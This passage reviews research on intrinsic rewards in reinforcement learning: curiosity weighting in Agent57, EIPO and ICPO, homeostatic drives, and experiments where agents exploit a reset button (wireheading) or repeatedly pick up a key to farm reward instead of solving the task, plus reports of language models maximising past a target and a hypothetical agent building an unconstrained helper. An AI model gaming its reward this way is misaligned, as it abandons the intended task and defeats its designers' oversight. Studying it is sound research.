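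*Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured empowerment over many steps. Its agent learned a range of skills and estimated its empowerment in a state from how reliably the skill it had used could be identified from the states that followed. A second policy then looked for states where this estimate was high. Mantiuk and colleagues had named the survival game Crafter as a next step for their work. In a faster version of that game, Ji and colleagues' agent gathered materials, made tools and fought off enemies, and early in training it built shelters. It unlocked 7 to 8 of the 22 achievements in each run, compared with about 5.5 for the best earlier intrinsic reward.

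Empowerment over many steps can therefore motivate a good deal of exploration by itself, but it doesn't always. In a simulated arena, the same method led a four-legged robot to walk to the centre and stay there. The results in Crafter also depended on the designers' choice to count only control over the agent's inventory. They left out health and hunger because learning to control those would include learning ways to lower them.

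Keller and colleagues provide some evidence for multiplying rewards. In the same version of Crafter, the best of their 24 rewards multiplied two measures of novelty, one relative to what the agent had seen recently and one relative to what it had seen over its lifetime. An agent trained with this reward and then given 500,000 steps of practice on the task scored 15.8, compared with 5.9 for one that started from scratch. But both measures reward curiosity, so we can learn little from this result about combining curiosity with competence.

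Belikov argues that intrinsic rewards could make up for one another's weaknesses and proposes a test in a world of predators and prey. The agents would need food, and their movements would become weaker and less reliable as their energy fell. An agent that stayed with one controllable toy would gradually lose the control that made the toy rewarding. Belikov has not yet reported results.

A theoretical example shows how a plain sum could fail. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) describe a machine with an alarm that may ring one day. When the agent starts the machine, it makes a permanent choice between inspecting the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but turns off a display, and keeping the display, whose digits it can control. The display provides 1 bit of empowerment at every other step, and they prove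 that an agent maximising empowerment never inspects the machine.

Adding information gain would not change that choice. An agent that keeps the display can still observe the alarm, so inspecting the machine mostly gives it the same information sooner. With the probabilities that Viteri and colleagues use and a discount factor of 0.99, inspecting is worth only about 0.05 bits more information than waiting, while control of the display is worth about 50 bits. The agent would inspect the machine only if information gain had a weight of roughly 900 or more. In the grid world, the agent could explore without losing control over its movements, but here it has to give up control to learn sooner.

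## Setting the weight of curiosity by its effect on an external score

Mantiuk and colleagues gave their two drives equal weight and suggested that future agents adjust the weights to the environment. Researchers who train agents on video games and other tasks already adjust the weight of curiosity during learning, but in an easier setting, where curiosity is weighed only against a task. They can use the agent's score on the task to test the weight, which should go up if more curiosity improves the score and down if it hurts the score.

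### Two kinds of curiosity with fixed weights

An earlier system, TEXPLORE-VANIR, combined two curiosity rewards without adjusting either. Hester and Stone (2015), in *Intrinsically motivated model learning for developing curious robots*, describe an agent that learns a model of its world with a random forest, a collection of decision trees that each learn from a different random part of the agent's experience. The reward for taking action a in state s is

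r = v · D(s, a) + n · δ(s, a)

D measures how much the trees disagree about what the action will do, by adding up the differences between the predictions of every pair of trees. δ is the distance from s to the nearest state in which the agent has already tried the action, after each state feature is scaled from 0 to 1. For example, if the two states differ in whether the agent holds a key (a distance of 1) and the agent's positions are a quarter of the room's width apart (0.25), δ is 1.25.

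D is zero when all the trees agree that an action has a random result, so this reward gives the agent no lasting reason to watch a noisy television. But the trees can also agree on a wrong prediction, especially in situations unlike any the agent has met. The novelty reward δ sends the agent to those situations.

Hester and Stone set v = 1 and n = 3 "based on informal testing". These numbers depend on details of the program that have little to do with how much each drive should count. For example, going from 5 trees to 10 with the same v would make the variance reward about 4.5 times larger, because the number of ordered pairs rises from 20 to 90.

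In the experiments, the agent moved through a simulated series of rooms. In each room it had to pick up a key if there was one, press a lock and leave through the door. After 1,000 steps with no external reward, its model was significantly more accurate than those of six other agents, including one rewarded for learning progress and one that acted at random. The agent then used its model in a task that gave 10 points for every room it left. It scored slightly more than the next best agent, but all the agents stayed far below the best possible total. In a further test, the agent received the points as well as both curiosity rewards from the start, and earned more points than versions with only one of the curiosity rewards.

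This is good evidence that the two rewards complement each other, but weaker evidence about balancing drives, because both rewards favour the unfamiliar and shrink as the agent learns. Hester and Stone report only one pair of weights for the combined agent, so we can't tell how far the weights could change before one reward made the other irrelevant.

### Never Give Up

Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020), in *Never Give Up*, combined two measures of novelty by multiplying them. Their reward was

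r_int = r_episode × min(max(α, 1), 5)

The first factor depends only on the current episode, which is one play of a game. It is roughly 1/√n, where n is the number of similar states the agent has already met in that episode. With n = 4 the factor is 0.5, and with n = 25 it is 0.2. The agent clears its memory of these states at the start of every episode.

The second factor, α, measures novelty over the agent's whole lifetime. It comes from the prediction error used in random network distillation:

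α = 1 + (error − average error) / (standard deviation of the error)

If the error is two standard deviations above average, α is 3 and a reward of 0.5 becomes 1.5. If the error is below average, α falls below 1, but the formula raises it to 1 and the reward stays at 0.5. Lifetime novelty can therefore multiply the reward by up to five but never reduce it. This lower limit keeps the reward from fading permanently, as curiosity rewards usually do. Instead, it falls within each episode and returns in the next, much like hunger.

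The agent compares states using only features that help to identify its own actions. Badia and colleagues tested this in randomly generated mazes whose walls changed colour at every step. With no external reward, the agent learned to follow each branch as far as it could and then backtrack. A version that used random features learned to avoid the walls, because touching one ended the episode. But it could then move back and forth between two positions, since the changing colours made every step look new.

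A curiosity reward that never fades will always affect behaviour, so the agent needs some way to switch it off. Badia and colleagues trained one neural network to represent 32 policies, each with its own weight β on curiosity:

r = r_ext + β r_int, with β from 0 to 0.3

The evaluated policy has β = 0, so it pursues only the game score. It shares a network with the curious policies and can benefit from what they learn. The discount factor also varies across policies, from 0.997 at β = 0 down to 0.99 at β = 0.3, so the most curious policy discounts future rewards most heavily.

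One weight was not enough. In Pong, where the best score is 21, an agent with a single policy at β = 0.3 scored −9.4, while the 32-policy agent scored 19.6. The single-policy agent's low score made it easy to see that curiosity had outweighed the task. The 32-policy agent averaged 8,400 points in *Pitfall!*, a game in which no earlier agent had scored above zero without human demonstrations or similar help. It beat the human benchmark in 51 of 57 Atari games.

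But the range of weights still came from a search. On the hard exploration games in the eight-game tuning set, a maximum β of 0.3 did better on average than 0.2 or 0.5. Badia and colleagues acknowledge that the right value depends on the size of the game's rewards, and suggest adapting it during training. Their agent also spent equal time on every policy, whether or not it helped in the game.

### Agent57

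Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, made two main changes. The first was to estimate the value of extrinsic and intrinsic reward with separate networks and add the results:

Q(s, a, j) = Q_ext(s, a, j) + β_j Q_int(s, a, j)

Q is the return the agent expects after taking action a in state s, and j is the policy's index. Suppose that picking up a coin has an extrinsic value of 0.9 and an intrinsic value of 0, while wandering has values of 0.2 and 5. At β = 0 the totals are 0.9 and 0.2, so the agent takes the coin. At β = 0.3 they are 0.9 and 1.7, so it wanders.

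Separate networks have the same mathematical goal as a single network, but each can adapt to the size and variability of its own reward. Badia and colleagues tested this in an empty room of 15 by 15 squares, where picking up a coin gave 1 point and ended the episode. The task conflicted directly with curiosity, because the most curious policy had to avoid the coin to visit every other square. As the largest β increased, the policy that pursued only points got worse at finding the coin with a single network, but was much less affected with separate networks. In the game *Surround*, which has a similar conflict, using separate networks raised the agent's score from that of a random player to nearly perfect.

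The second change let the game score decide which policy to use. Agent57 treats this as a *bandit* problem, named after slot machines, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. Each option is one of 32 pairs of a curiosity weight and a discount factor. The agent picks a pair at the start of an episode, plays the whole episode with it and records the total game score as the payoff. A common rule for choosing the next option is to take the highest value of

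average score + c √(ln t / n)

where t is the number of recent episodes, n is the number of those that used the option, and c is a constant. The second term is a bonus for options that the agent has seldom tried. With t = 20, c = 0.5 and scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the calculation might look like this:

| Curiosity weight β | Recent episodes | Average score | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
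| 0 | 12 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 6 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.61 | 0.81 |

The agent plays the next episode with β = 0.1. If it keeps choosing that weight, the bonus for 0.1 shrinks and the agent eventually tries another. Agent57 uses a slightly modified version of this rule. While collecting experience, it considers only the last 160 episodes, so old results don't count once the agent's skills have changed, and it chooses the weight at random half the time.

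The preferred pair of curiosity weight and discount factor differed between games and often changed during training. In *Hero*, strong curiosity and a low discount factor did best throughout. In *Gravitar* and *James Bond*, the agent began with curious policies and later switched to ones that gave more weight to the score and used a higher discount factor.

Agent57 was the first learning agent to beat the human benchmark in all 57 games. It passed the benchmark in 51 of them within 5 billion frames (single images of the game), but needed 78 billion for *Skiing*, or about 41 years of play at 60 frames per second. A successor, MEME, learned much faster in some games. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) reports that MEME scored about 218,000 in *Asteroids* after 200 million frames, compared with 105,000 for Agent57 after 90 billion. In *Alien*, however, MEME was still well behind Agent57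 after a billion frames.

Some of Agent57's success came from adjusting the discount factor rather than curiosity. When Badia and colleagues added the bandit to R2D2, an agent with no curiosity reward, the bandit could choose only the discount factor. It raised the average score by nearly 20 percentage points on ten difficult games, with each game's score capped at the human level. The improvement was smaller when they added the bandit to Never Give Up with separate networks. Success in *Skiing* depended on a discount factor of 0.9999.

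### Curiosity that may not lower the score

Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, replaced the list of weights with a constraint. Their method, EIPO, maximises the sum of task reward and curiosity reward, on condition that the agent earns as much task reward as it would by pursuing the task alone:

maximise J_ext+int(π), subject to J_ext(π) = max J_ext

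J is the expected return and π is the policy. Nobody knows the maximum in advance, so EIPO trains a second policy on task reward alone and uses its score as an estimate. The first policy, which is also curious, learns from the reward

(1 + α) r_ext + λ r_int

Here λ is fixed and α, which cannot be negative, changes during training:

α ← α − η × (score of the curious policy − score of the task-only policy)

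Suppose α = 0.5 and the step size η is 0.1. If the curious policy scores 8 and the task-only policy scores 10, α rises to 0.7, and the weight of curiosity relative to the task falls from λ/1.5 to λ/1.7. If the curious policy scores 12 instead, α falls to 0.3 and the relative weight rises to λ/1.3. Because α can't go below zero, the relative weight never exceeds λ, which the designer still chooses.

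In practice, the algorithm estimates the difference in scores from the experience of one policy at a time. This works only if the two policies behave similarly, so the algorithm limits how far they can diverge in a single update.

Chen and colleagues used a small world to illustrate the problem. A goal at the top gave 1 point for every step the agent stayed there. Dots appeared at random places along a corridor at the bottom, so the corridor always looked new. The corridor distracted an agent with a fixed weight on curiosity, and that agent scored worse than one with no curiosity. EIPO did better than both. Its α fell at first, which encouraged exploration, and rose after the agent found the goal.

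They then compared methods on 61 Atari games by estimating the probability that one would outscore another in a randomly chosen game. An agent with a fixed weight on curiosity had a probability of 0.49 of beating an agent with no curiosity, so the curiosity reward made no difference on average. EIPO had a probability of 0.65 of beating the agent with no curiosity and 0.59 of beating an agent whose curiosity weight fell on a fixed schedule. In most games α rose during training, but in some, such as *Carnival*, it fell near the end and the score jumped. A schedule that only reduces curiosity would have missed this gain.

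On a selection of games, EIPO also beat fixed weights that Chen and colleagues had tuned for each game. This suggests that changing the weight during training works better than keeping it at one well-chosen value. However, the gains were less consistent in early tests with a different curiosity reward. The starting value of α and the step size may need tuning for each drive, which would bring back some of the work the method was meant to remove.

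### A different weight in each state

The bandit and the constraint both set one weight for the whole world at a given time. Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, let the weight depend on where the agent is. They argue that two places may be equally novel even though exploring one leads to the goal and exploring the other leads nowhere. Their method, ACWI, uses the reward

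r = r_ext + α β(s) r_int

where α is fixed at 0.001 and a small neural network sets β(s) between 0.1 and 2. The network learns to make the weighted curiosity reward, β(s) r_int, correlate with the task reward that the agent goes on to collect. Suppose that half of the agent's recent steps were in a corridor leading to a key and later earned task reward, while the other half were in a dead end and earned none. If the curiosity reward is the same in both places, equal weights give no correlation. Weights of 2 in the corridor and 0.1 in the dead end give a perfect one.

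Doubling every weight doesn't change the correlation, so the task determines which places get more curiosity than others but doesn't directly determine how much curiosity the agent has overall. That depends on α, the limits on β, and a penalty that pulls β towards 1, all of which Nguyen and Nguyen chose. The correlation also doesn't show that exploration caused the success. Future reward is highest close to the goal, so the method may give curiosity more weight in places where the agent was about to succeed anyway.

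Nguyen and Nguyen tested ACWI on five grid-world tasks with keys, doors and sparse rewards, and compared it with five fixed weights and with no curiosity. In four of the tasks, ACWI learned faster early on and varied less between runs. Its main advantage was reliability, since a well-chosen fixed weight could also do well in a particular task. In the two tasks where they tracked β in detail, β began to vary across the world, then fell towards its minimum in most places as the agent mastered the task.

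ACWI had no clear advantage on the fifth task, a large empty room with a reward only at the goal. Most attempts earned no reward, so the curiosity reward had nothing to correlate with, and β stayed close to 1.

An earlier method called AIRS applies the same idea to the choice between drives. According to Nguyen and Nguyen, it uses a bandit to switch among several intrinsic rewards based on the task return it expects from each. This is closer to arbitration between drives than anything in Agent57, but the choice still depends on task return.

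### Capping curiosity in language models

Language models that learn to solve problems by reinforcement learning usually get a reward from a program that checks their answers. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ICPO*, added an intrinsic reward for answers that the model itself considered less likely, which resembles novelty. To keep this reward from dominating, they capped it:

R = R_check + ω × min(S, |R_check| / τ)

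R_check is the checker's reward, S is the intrinsic reward, and τ is 2. With ω = 1, the intrinsic reward can add at most half of the checker's reward. An answer gets 1 from the checker if it is correct and in the right format, and 0.1 if only the format is right. Wang and colleagues give an example with five answers to one question, listed here from the least likely to the most likely:

| Correct? | R_check | S | Cap | R |
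|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0.1 | 0.574 | 0.05 | 0.150 |
| Yes | 1.0 | 0.414 | 0.50 | 1.414 |
| Yes | 1.0 | 0.363 | 0.50 | 1.363 |
| No | 0.1 | 0.168 | 0.05 | 0.150 |
| No | 0.1 | 0.020 | 0.05 | 0.120 |

A wrong answer has the largest intrinsic reward, which the cap cuts from 0.574 to 0.05. The less likely of the two correct answers gets the most reward overall.

The weight ω also follows a schedule, rising during the first 40% of training and then falling steadily. With this schedule, a model with 7 billion parameters averaged 57.2% on four general benchmarks and 51.9% on three mathematical ones, compared with 54.7% and 49.7% without the intrinsic reward. With a constant ω it averaged 55.4% and 49.5%, so most of the benefit depended on changing the weight during training. The schedule was fixed, so ω, unlike the weight in EIPO, did not respond to the model's score.

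The cap does not always prevent the intrinsic reward from dominating. ICPO adds the intrinsic reward before normalising the rewards within each group of answers, whereas *ExTra* adds its bonus afterwards. When every answer in an ICPO group is correct, the external rewards are equal, so the intrinsic reward alone determines what the model learns from that group, however small the cap has made it.

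Wang and colleagues consider this a benefit, because without it the model would learn nothing from such a group. They tested it by training on questions that an earlier version of the model had always answered correctly or always answered incorrectly. The model reached 68.5% on a mathematical benchmark, compared with 56.2% without the intrinsic reward. They warn that the method fails if the checker is completely wrong, because it then encourages unlikely answers that are bad.

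Kashirskiy and Makarov (2026), in *SuS*, describe a combination of two intrinsic rewards that pull in opposite directions. *Stability* rewards a model for keeping to its current way of solving a problem, and *surprise* rewards an unexpected change of approach:

r_int = λ₁ × stability + λ₂ × surprise

The model receives this bonus only for correct answers. On 200 school mathematics problems, a small language model solved 14.2% at the first attempt with both rewards, 12.5% with stability alone, 13.1% with surprise alone and 12.1% with neither. The gap between the best and worst results is about four problems. With five attempts at each problem, the gap was larger, with a best result of 46.8% and a worst of 37.1%.

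These results are hard to use as evidence about balancing opposed drives because it is unclear how the drives were weighted. Kashirskiy and Makarov write that the model learns the weights λ₁ and λ₂ during training, but their list of settings gives them as 1.0 and 0.0. With those values, surprise would have no effect, and the combined model should have done no better than the one with stability alone. Their text also defines stability as the similarity between two representations, but their algorithm computes it as one minus that similarity, which rewards change.

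### When there is no score

A robot may have time to explore before anyone gives it a task. Metzen and Kirchner (2013), in *Incremental learning of skill collections based on intrinsic motivation*, call this a developmental period and compare it to childhood. None of the adaptive methods can choose a weight during such a period, although several of the agents would still explore. The entries in the table come from the formulas above and, for ACWI, also from the experiment in the empty room.

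| Method | What sets the weight | If the external reward is always zero |
|---|---|---|
| TEXPLORE-VANIR | Its designers | Both drives keep their fixed weights |
| Never Give Up | A fixed list of 32 weights | The agent explores, but the weights lose their meaning |
| Agent57 | Total score per episode | It tries all 32 options about equally often |
| EIPO | The gap between two policies' scores | α stays near its starting value |
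| ACWI | Correlation with later task reward | β stays near 1 |
| ICPO | A cap proportional to the checker's reward, and a schedule | No intrinsic reward |
| SuS | Unclear | No intrinsic reward |

In Never Give Up and Agent57, the weight on curiosity matters only relative to the task reward. If the task reward is always zero, multiplying the curiosity reward by 0.1 or by 0.3 leaves the best policy unchanged, so the curious policies differ only in their discount factors. Every option in Agent57's bandit would then have an average score of zero, and the bandit would pick whichever it had tried least.

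Never Give Up beat the average human score on five Atari games even when Badia and colleagues removed the game's reward during training. Those games tend to reward players for surviving and reaching new places, which a curious agent does anyway. The result shows that the curiosity reward suits these games, but it doesn't show that the agent can find the right amount of curiosity by itself.

TEXPLORE-VANIR is the clearest exception, because it combined two drives and learned a useful model with no external reward. It could do so because Hester and Stone had already fixed the weights. In 2015, they also pointed out the limitation of adaptive methods when discussing an older one, Policy Gradient Reward Design. The technique adjusts intrinsic rewards according to their effect on the true task reward, so it can't work when nobody has specified that reward.

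Replacing the external score with one of the agent's own drives would make that drive dominant. Chen and colleagues note that nothing in EIPO is specific to intrinsic rewards, so a designer could require that curiosity never lower competence. A robot that could otherwise alternate between the two drives would then have to pursue competence alone, because any time spent on curiosity would reduce its competence reward. If the designer protected curiosity instead, the robot would never practise. A bandit that used one drive's reward as its payoff would have the same bias, and one that used the sum of both would need weights for the sum.

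## Needs that can be satisfied, and agents that satisfy them without doing the task

The adaptive methods in the last section needed an external score to limit curiosity. A need limits itself, because it stops producing reward once it reaches its preferred level. Hull's account of motivation relied on this idea, and Keramati and Gutkin (2014) turned it into a reward function for a learning agent in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*. Other researchers have since argued that limited rewards should be safer, because an agent gains little from exploiting them. Experiments from 2026 suggest that an agent can still exploit a reward even when a limit has removed the incentive to do so.

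### Reward as a fall in drive

Keramati and Gutkin describe an animal's body as a list of levels h₁, h₂ and so on, such as blood sugar and temperature, each with a preferred level h*. They combine the distances from these preferred levels into one number, the total drive:

D = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

The reward for an outcome is the amount by which it lowers the total drive:

r = D(before) − D(after)

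Eating when already full takes the animal further from its preferred level, so the reward is negative.

The numbers n and m determine how the needs compete. Suppose an animal is 0.6 short of food and 0.2 short of water, and one mouthful of either reduces the matching shortage by 0.1. The last column shows what the same mouthful of water would be worth to an animal with no hunger.

| Total drive | Eating | Drinking | Drinking when not hungry |
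|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of distances (n = 1, m = 1) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Sum of squares (n = 2, m = 1) | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Square root of the sum of squares (n = 2, m = 2) | 0.094 | 0.024 | 0.10 |

Plain distances give the animal no reason to attend to the more neglected need, but squaring them makes the larger shortage count for more, as it did for the robot that was short of energy and water. The animal therefore eats until its two shortages are about equal and then alternates.

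Taking the square root also makes a strong need suppress the others. Hunger now reduces the reward for drinking from 0.10 to 0.024. Keramati and Gutkin choose n > m > 1, which makes an outcome more rewarding when the animal is more deprived of it and less rewarding when the animal has other, more urgent needs. They point out that animals short of calcium have less appetite for phosphorus, and that hunger inhibits sexual behaviour. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) reports that later experiments have also found this kind of competition between needs.

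An agent with this reward needs no separate mechanism to choose between its needs, but somebody (or evolution) still has to set the scale of each need and the values of n and m.

Keramati and Gutkin also proved that an agent that maximises this reward keeps its body as stable as possible, provided that it discounts the future. The proof comes down to rearranging a sum. If D₀ is the total drive at the start and D₁, D₂ and so on are its later values, then

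r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The agent can't change the starting drive, D₀, so it gets the most reward by keeping all later drive values small. Without discounting, the intermediate values cancel, and the total reward is the starting drive minus the final one. An agent that starved all day and ate one large meal in the evening would then get the same total reward as one that ate regularly.

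### When the signal and the need come apart

Digestion is slow, yet food is rewarding as soon as it reaches the mouth. Keramati and Gutkin therefore propose that the brain calculates the reward from taste and other sensations, which predict what the food will do for the body. They cite an experiment in which thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to the mouth, while a group that received the same amount directly into the stomach never learned to. Water delivered to the stomach still counted towards satiation, since animals that received some water by each route stopped after the same total amount.

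The reward therefore depends on a signal that usually tracks the need but can be wrong. Saccharin is sweet and has no calories, so an animal that eats it gets the reward for food without the benefit. This could also explain overeating of very tasty food.

An artificial agent has a similar weakness if it can influence the numbers used to calculate its reward. Getting reward this way, without doing what the reward was meant to encourage, is called *wireheading*. For example, a robot rewarded for charging its battery might learn to alter its voltage sensor's reading instead.

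### The case for goals with a limit

Roland Pihlakas, an independent researcher, argues that designers should give AI systems needs of this kind. The main argument of *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024; early versions listed Joel Pyykkö as co-author) is that a goal with an upper limit gives an agent less reason to take extreme action. An agent that wants as much of something as possible always has a reason to go further, while one that wants a certain amount has no reason to continue once it has that amount, and loses reward if it does.

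The argument also depends on having several needs. A surplus of food doesn't make up for a shortage of water, so an agent can't do well by maximising whichever is easiest to get. For goals without a natural limit, such as earning money, Pihlakas recommends diminishing returns. Safety goals should act as soft constraints. The agent may trade them off a little, but they gain weight rapidly as it moves further from the target.

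A limited goal might still lead to extreme behaviour. An agent that has to keep exactly 100 paperclips in a bin can always become slightly more certain that they are there. If the agent is designed to avoid effort, it might build a second agent without that constraint to guard the bin. The first agent's other needs would discourage this only if the second agent's activities interfered with them.

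Pihlakas built a set of small grid worlds to test whether agents can handle such goals. In one, an agent moves around a five-by-five grid containing food and drink. It can sense its own levels of both, and it loses points when either is too low or too high. A program with hand-written rules scored 16 points on average, while an agent that moved at random scored −182. Three standard learning algorithms, each in three versions, scored between −182 and −185 after about a million steps of training, so none did better than random movement. One of the algorithms, DQN, collected food almost perfectly in another world, where more food was always better.

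This shows that a limited goal can be much harder to learn than an unlimited one. It doesn't test the safety argument, because the behaviour of an agent that can't keep itself fed is little evidence of what a well-fed agent would do. A small language model, GPT-4o-mini, also scored −185, but Pihlakas ran it only once. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta later found that language models in some scenarios ignored the target level and kept maximising. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) describes these failures as systematic.

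### A reward that cannot exceed 0.75

*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) tests whether limiting the total reward prevents agents from exploiting it. The agents learned with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm, in two small grid worlds. In DoorKey, the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal square within 640 steps. In KeyCorridor, it must find a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball within 270 steps. The agent sees only the seven-by-seven square of cells in front of it. If it solves the task after t of the T steps allowed, it receives a reward of 1 − 0.9t/T.

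Metoyer added three needs. The explore need falls when the agent sees a view that is new in that episode, so it acts as a novelty drive. In DoorKey, the grasp need falls when the agent picks something up, and the open need falls when it opens or closes a door. These two resemble effectance, but they also reward steps towards the goal. Each need has a preferred level of 0, starts every episode at 0.5 and grows a little at each step until it reaches 1. The total drive is the sum of squares,

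D = h²(explore) + h²(grasp) + h²(open)

and the reward at each step is the fall in D.

To find the most that an agent can earn from its needs, add up the rewards in one episode:

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + (D₂ − D₃) + … = D₀ − D(end)

Every value between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so they cancel. The final drive can't be below zero, so the total can't exceed D₀ = 0.5² + 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.75. The limit also holds with discounting.

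The agent gains no net reward by letting the needs grow back and satisfying them again. If all three are at 0 and grow by 1/160 per step, they reach 0.25 after 40 steps. Over those steps, the total drive rises by 3 × 0.25² ≈ 0.19, and the agent receives that increase as negative reward. Satisfying the needs again only returns the 0.19 it lost.

### Why solving the task still pays more

Metoyer then gave some agents a shortcut. One of the seven actions in these worlds normally does nothing, but in these runs it set all three needs to zero. An agent that used this reset as its first action received 0.75 immediately, and the proof shows that it could earn no more than that from its needs for the rest of the episode.

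The agent could still earn the task reward after resetting its needs. The shortest solutions in DoorKey took a median of 17 steps, which gives a task reward of 1 − 0.9 × 17/640 ≈ 0.98, or about 0.83 after discounting. During those 17 steps, each need would grow back by about 0.1 at most, reducing the agent's return by no more than 0.03. An agent that resets its needs and then solves the task therefore gets at least 0.75 + 0.83 − 0.03 = 1.55, about twice what it could get without solving the task.

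Metoyer checked this in 200 layouts of each world by finding the shortest solution and calculating its return. In every layout, and at every growth rate used in the experiments, some solution had a return above 0.75. In the settings with a reset, the best solution always returned at least 1.46. At the fastest growth rate, 1/20 per step, the shortest path in 35 of the DoorKey layouts returned no more than 0.75, because the needs grew so much on the way. The agent could still exceed 0.75 in those layouts by dropping the key and picking it up again once.

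Metoyer made these calculations after the experiments, and they assume that the agent sees the whole layout, which it did not. But according to them, the best strategy was to use the reset once or twice and then solve the task. This differs from most earlier work on wireheading, where an agent earned the most reward by tampering with the reward.

### What the agents learned

With the reset, 2 of 80 training runs in DoorKey produced an agent that reliably solved the task, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In KeyCorridor, none of the 20 runs with the reset did, compared with all 20 without it. An agent counted as reliably solving the task if it succeeded at least 90% of the time in the last tenth of its two million training steps.

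The agents with the reset stayed satisfied. Their average total drive was between 0.02 and 0.04, compared with 0.75 at the start of an episode, and they collected 93–96% of the maximum reward from their needs. They picked up the key in most episodes but opened the door in only 14–17% of them, and most episodes ran almost to the time limit.

Metoyer describes the result as a failure to learn the task, in which the agents adjusted how often they pressed the reset button to how fast their needs grew. An agent choosing among the seven actions at random would press it on 14% of steps. The trained agents pressed it on only 6–10% of steps when their needs grew slowly, and on 19–27% when their needs grew faster. Their other choices also remained close to random, so it would be misleading to say that they learned to press the button all day.

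Without the reset, unmet needs guide the agent, because picking up the key and opening the door both produce reward. With the reset, an agent that has just emptied its needs gets almost no reward for either. This explains why the needs would stop helping, but not why agents did worse than with the task reward alone. In one DoorKey setting, agents with only the task reward solved the task in 11 of 20 runs. Adding the needs raised this to 20 of 20, and adding the reset as well reduced it to 1 of 20.

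Metoyer suggests that this happens because even random behaviour presses the reset often enough to collect most of the available reward. Each press gives a small, immediate reward, while the task reward is rare. PPO rescaled its learning signal in each batch of experience, so the frequent small rewards may have outweighed the occasional large one. Consistent with this, all but one of the 80 agents reached the goal at least once, typically within the first 30,000 steps, but very few had begun to learn the task before they failed. Metoyer did not test the explanation directly, and turning off the rescaling wouldn't settle it, because without rescaling even agents with only the task reward never learned DoorKey.

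### Charging for each reset

A small charge for using the reset solved the problem. These results are from DoorKey with needs that grew by 1/160 per step:

| Cost per press | Runs solved | Steps spent pressing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0% |

Metoyer had predicted that agents would still fail with a penalty of 0.1 per press. A rough calculation shows why they might not have failed. With a penalty of 0.01, the agents pressed about 27 times per episode and lost 0.27, well below the 0.75 that the needs could provide. With a penalty of 0.1, they would lose 2.70 for the same behaviour, more than three times what the needs could provide.

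In a simplified version of the world, any penalty above about 0.011 was enough to make the best strategy avoid the reset, because the agent satisfies its needs on the way to the goal anyway. Agents penalized 0.1 per press learned more slowly than agents with no reset. A designer could use this remedy only after identifying the shortcut and finding a way to penalize it.

### One need served and two neglected

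Some agents without the reset also failed, because they repeatedly picked up and dropped the key, satisfying the grasp need with each pickup. Metoyer calls this *farming* and distinguishes it from wireheading, because the agent really does what the reward function rewards. Farming was more common when the needs grew faster. In DoorKey, no agents farmed at a growth rate of 1/160 per step, but 9 of 20 did at 1/40 and 18 of 20 at 1/30.

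This is a clear case of dominance among needs. In recordings of the agents with the fastest-growing needs, the grasp need averaged between 0.10 and 0.33, while the explore need averaged more than 0.9 and the open need stayed at its maximum of 1. This difference is visible because the experiment recorded each need separately.

Squaring the distances was supposed to prevent such neglect, and it did make satisfying a neglected need far more rewarding. If the agent picks up the key every four steps while that need grows by 1/20 per step, the need reaches 0.2 and satisfying it gives a reward of 0.2² = 0.04. Opening the door when the open need is at 1 would give a reward of 1, which is 25 times as large. But an agent that spends its time with the key has little chance to discover this. The neglect also brings no further penalty once the open need reaches its maximum, because the reward depends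 on changes in the needs and that need has stopped changing.

Like the agents with the reset, these agents had learned a strategy much worse than the best one. An agent that ends an episode with two needs at 1 and the third at 0.2 has a total reward of 0.75 − (1 + 1 + 0.04) = −1.29, and the agents in the recordings received between −1.54 and −1.27.

When some agents began training in the room with the goal, 10 of 20 still ended up farming, about the same as before. This counts against Metoyer's first suspicion that agents fell into the habit before they had ever found the goal. In DoorKey, farming disappeared when PPO did not rescale its learning signal. In KeyCorridor, agents picked up the key repeatedly early in training, and then almost all stopped. A formula that favours the most neglected need therefore doesn't guarantee that a learning agent will attend to that need, and whether the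 agent does can depend on a detail of the learning algorithm.

Metoyer also compared two versions of curiosity: the explore need alone and an ordinary novelty bonus, which shrinks each time a view recurs within an episode. Metoyer multiplied the need's reward by a constant to match the bonus's average return under random behaviour. After this scaling, the need could give a reward of at most 0.5² × 1.226 ≈ 0.31 per episode when it grew slowly and 0.5² × 7.355 ≈ 1.84 when it grew faster. Agents with the novelty bonus solved DoorKey in 17 of 20 runs. Agents with the explore need solved it in 11 of 20 runs when the need grew slowly and in none when it grew faster. Metoyer concluded that most of the benefit of the three needs had come from rewarding the agent for picking up the key and opening the door, actions the designer had chosen with the task in mind.

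### Letting a search choose the drives

Metoyer chose the three needs and their sizes by hand. The alternative is to try many combinations and keep the one that works best. Singh, Lewis and Barto, in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, set out a framework for this that treats drives as products of evolution. It distinguishes the reward, which an agent learns from during its life, from *fitness*, which measures how well that life went. The best reward function is the one that gives the highest average fitness:

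r\* = the r that maximises the average of F(history of an agent that learns from r)

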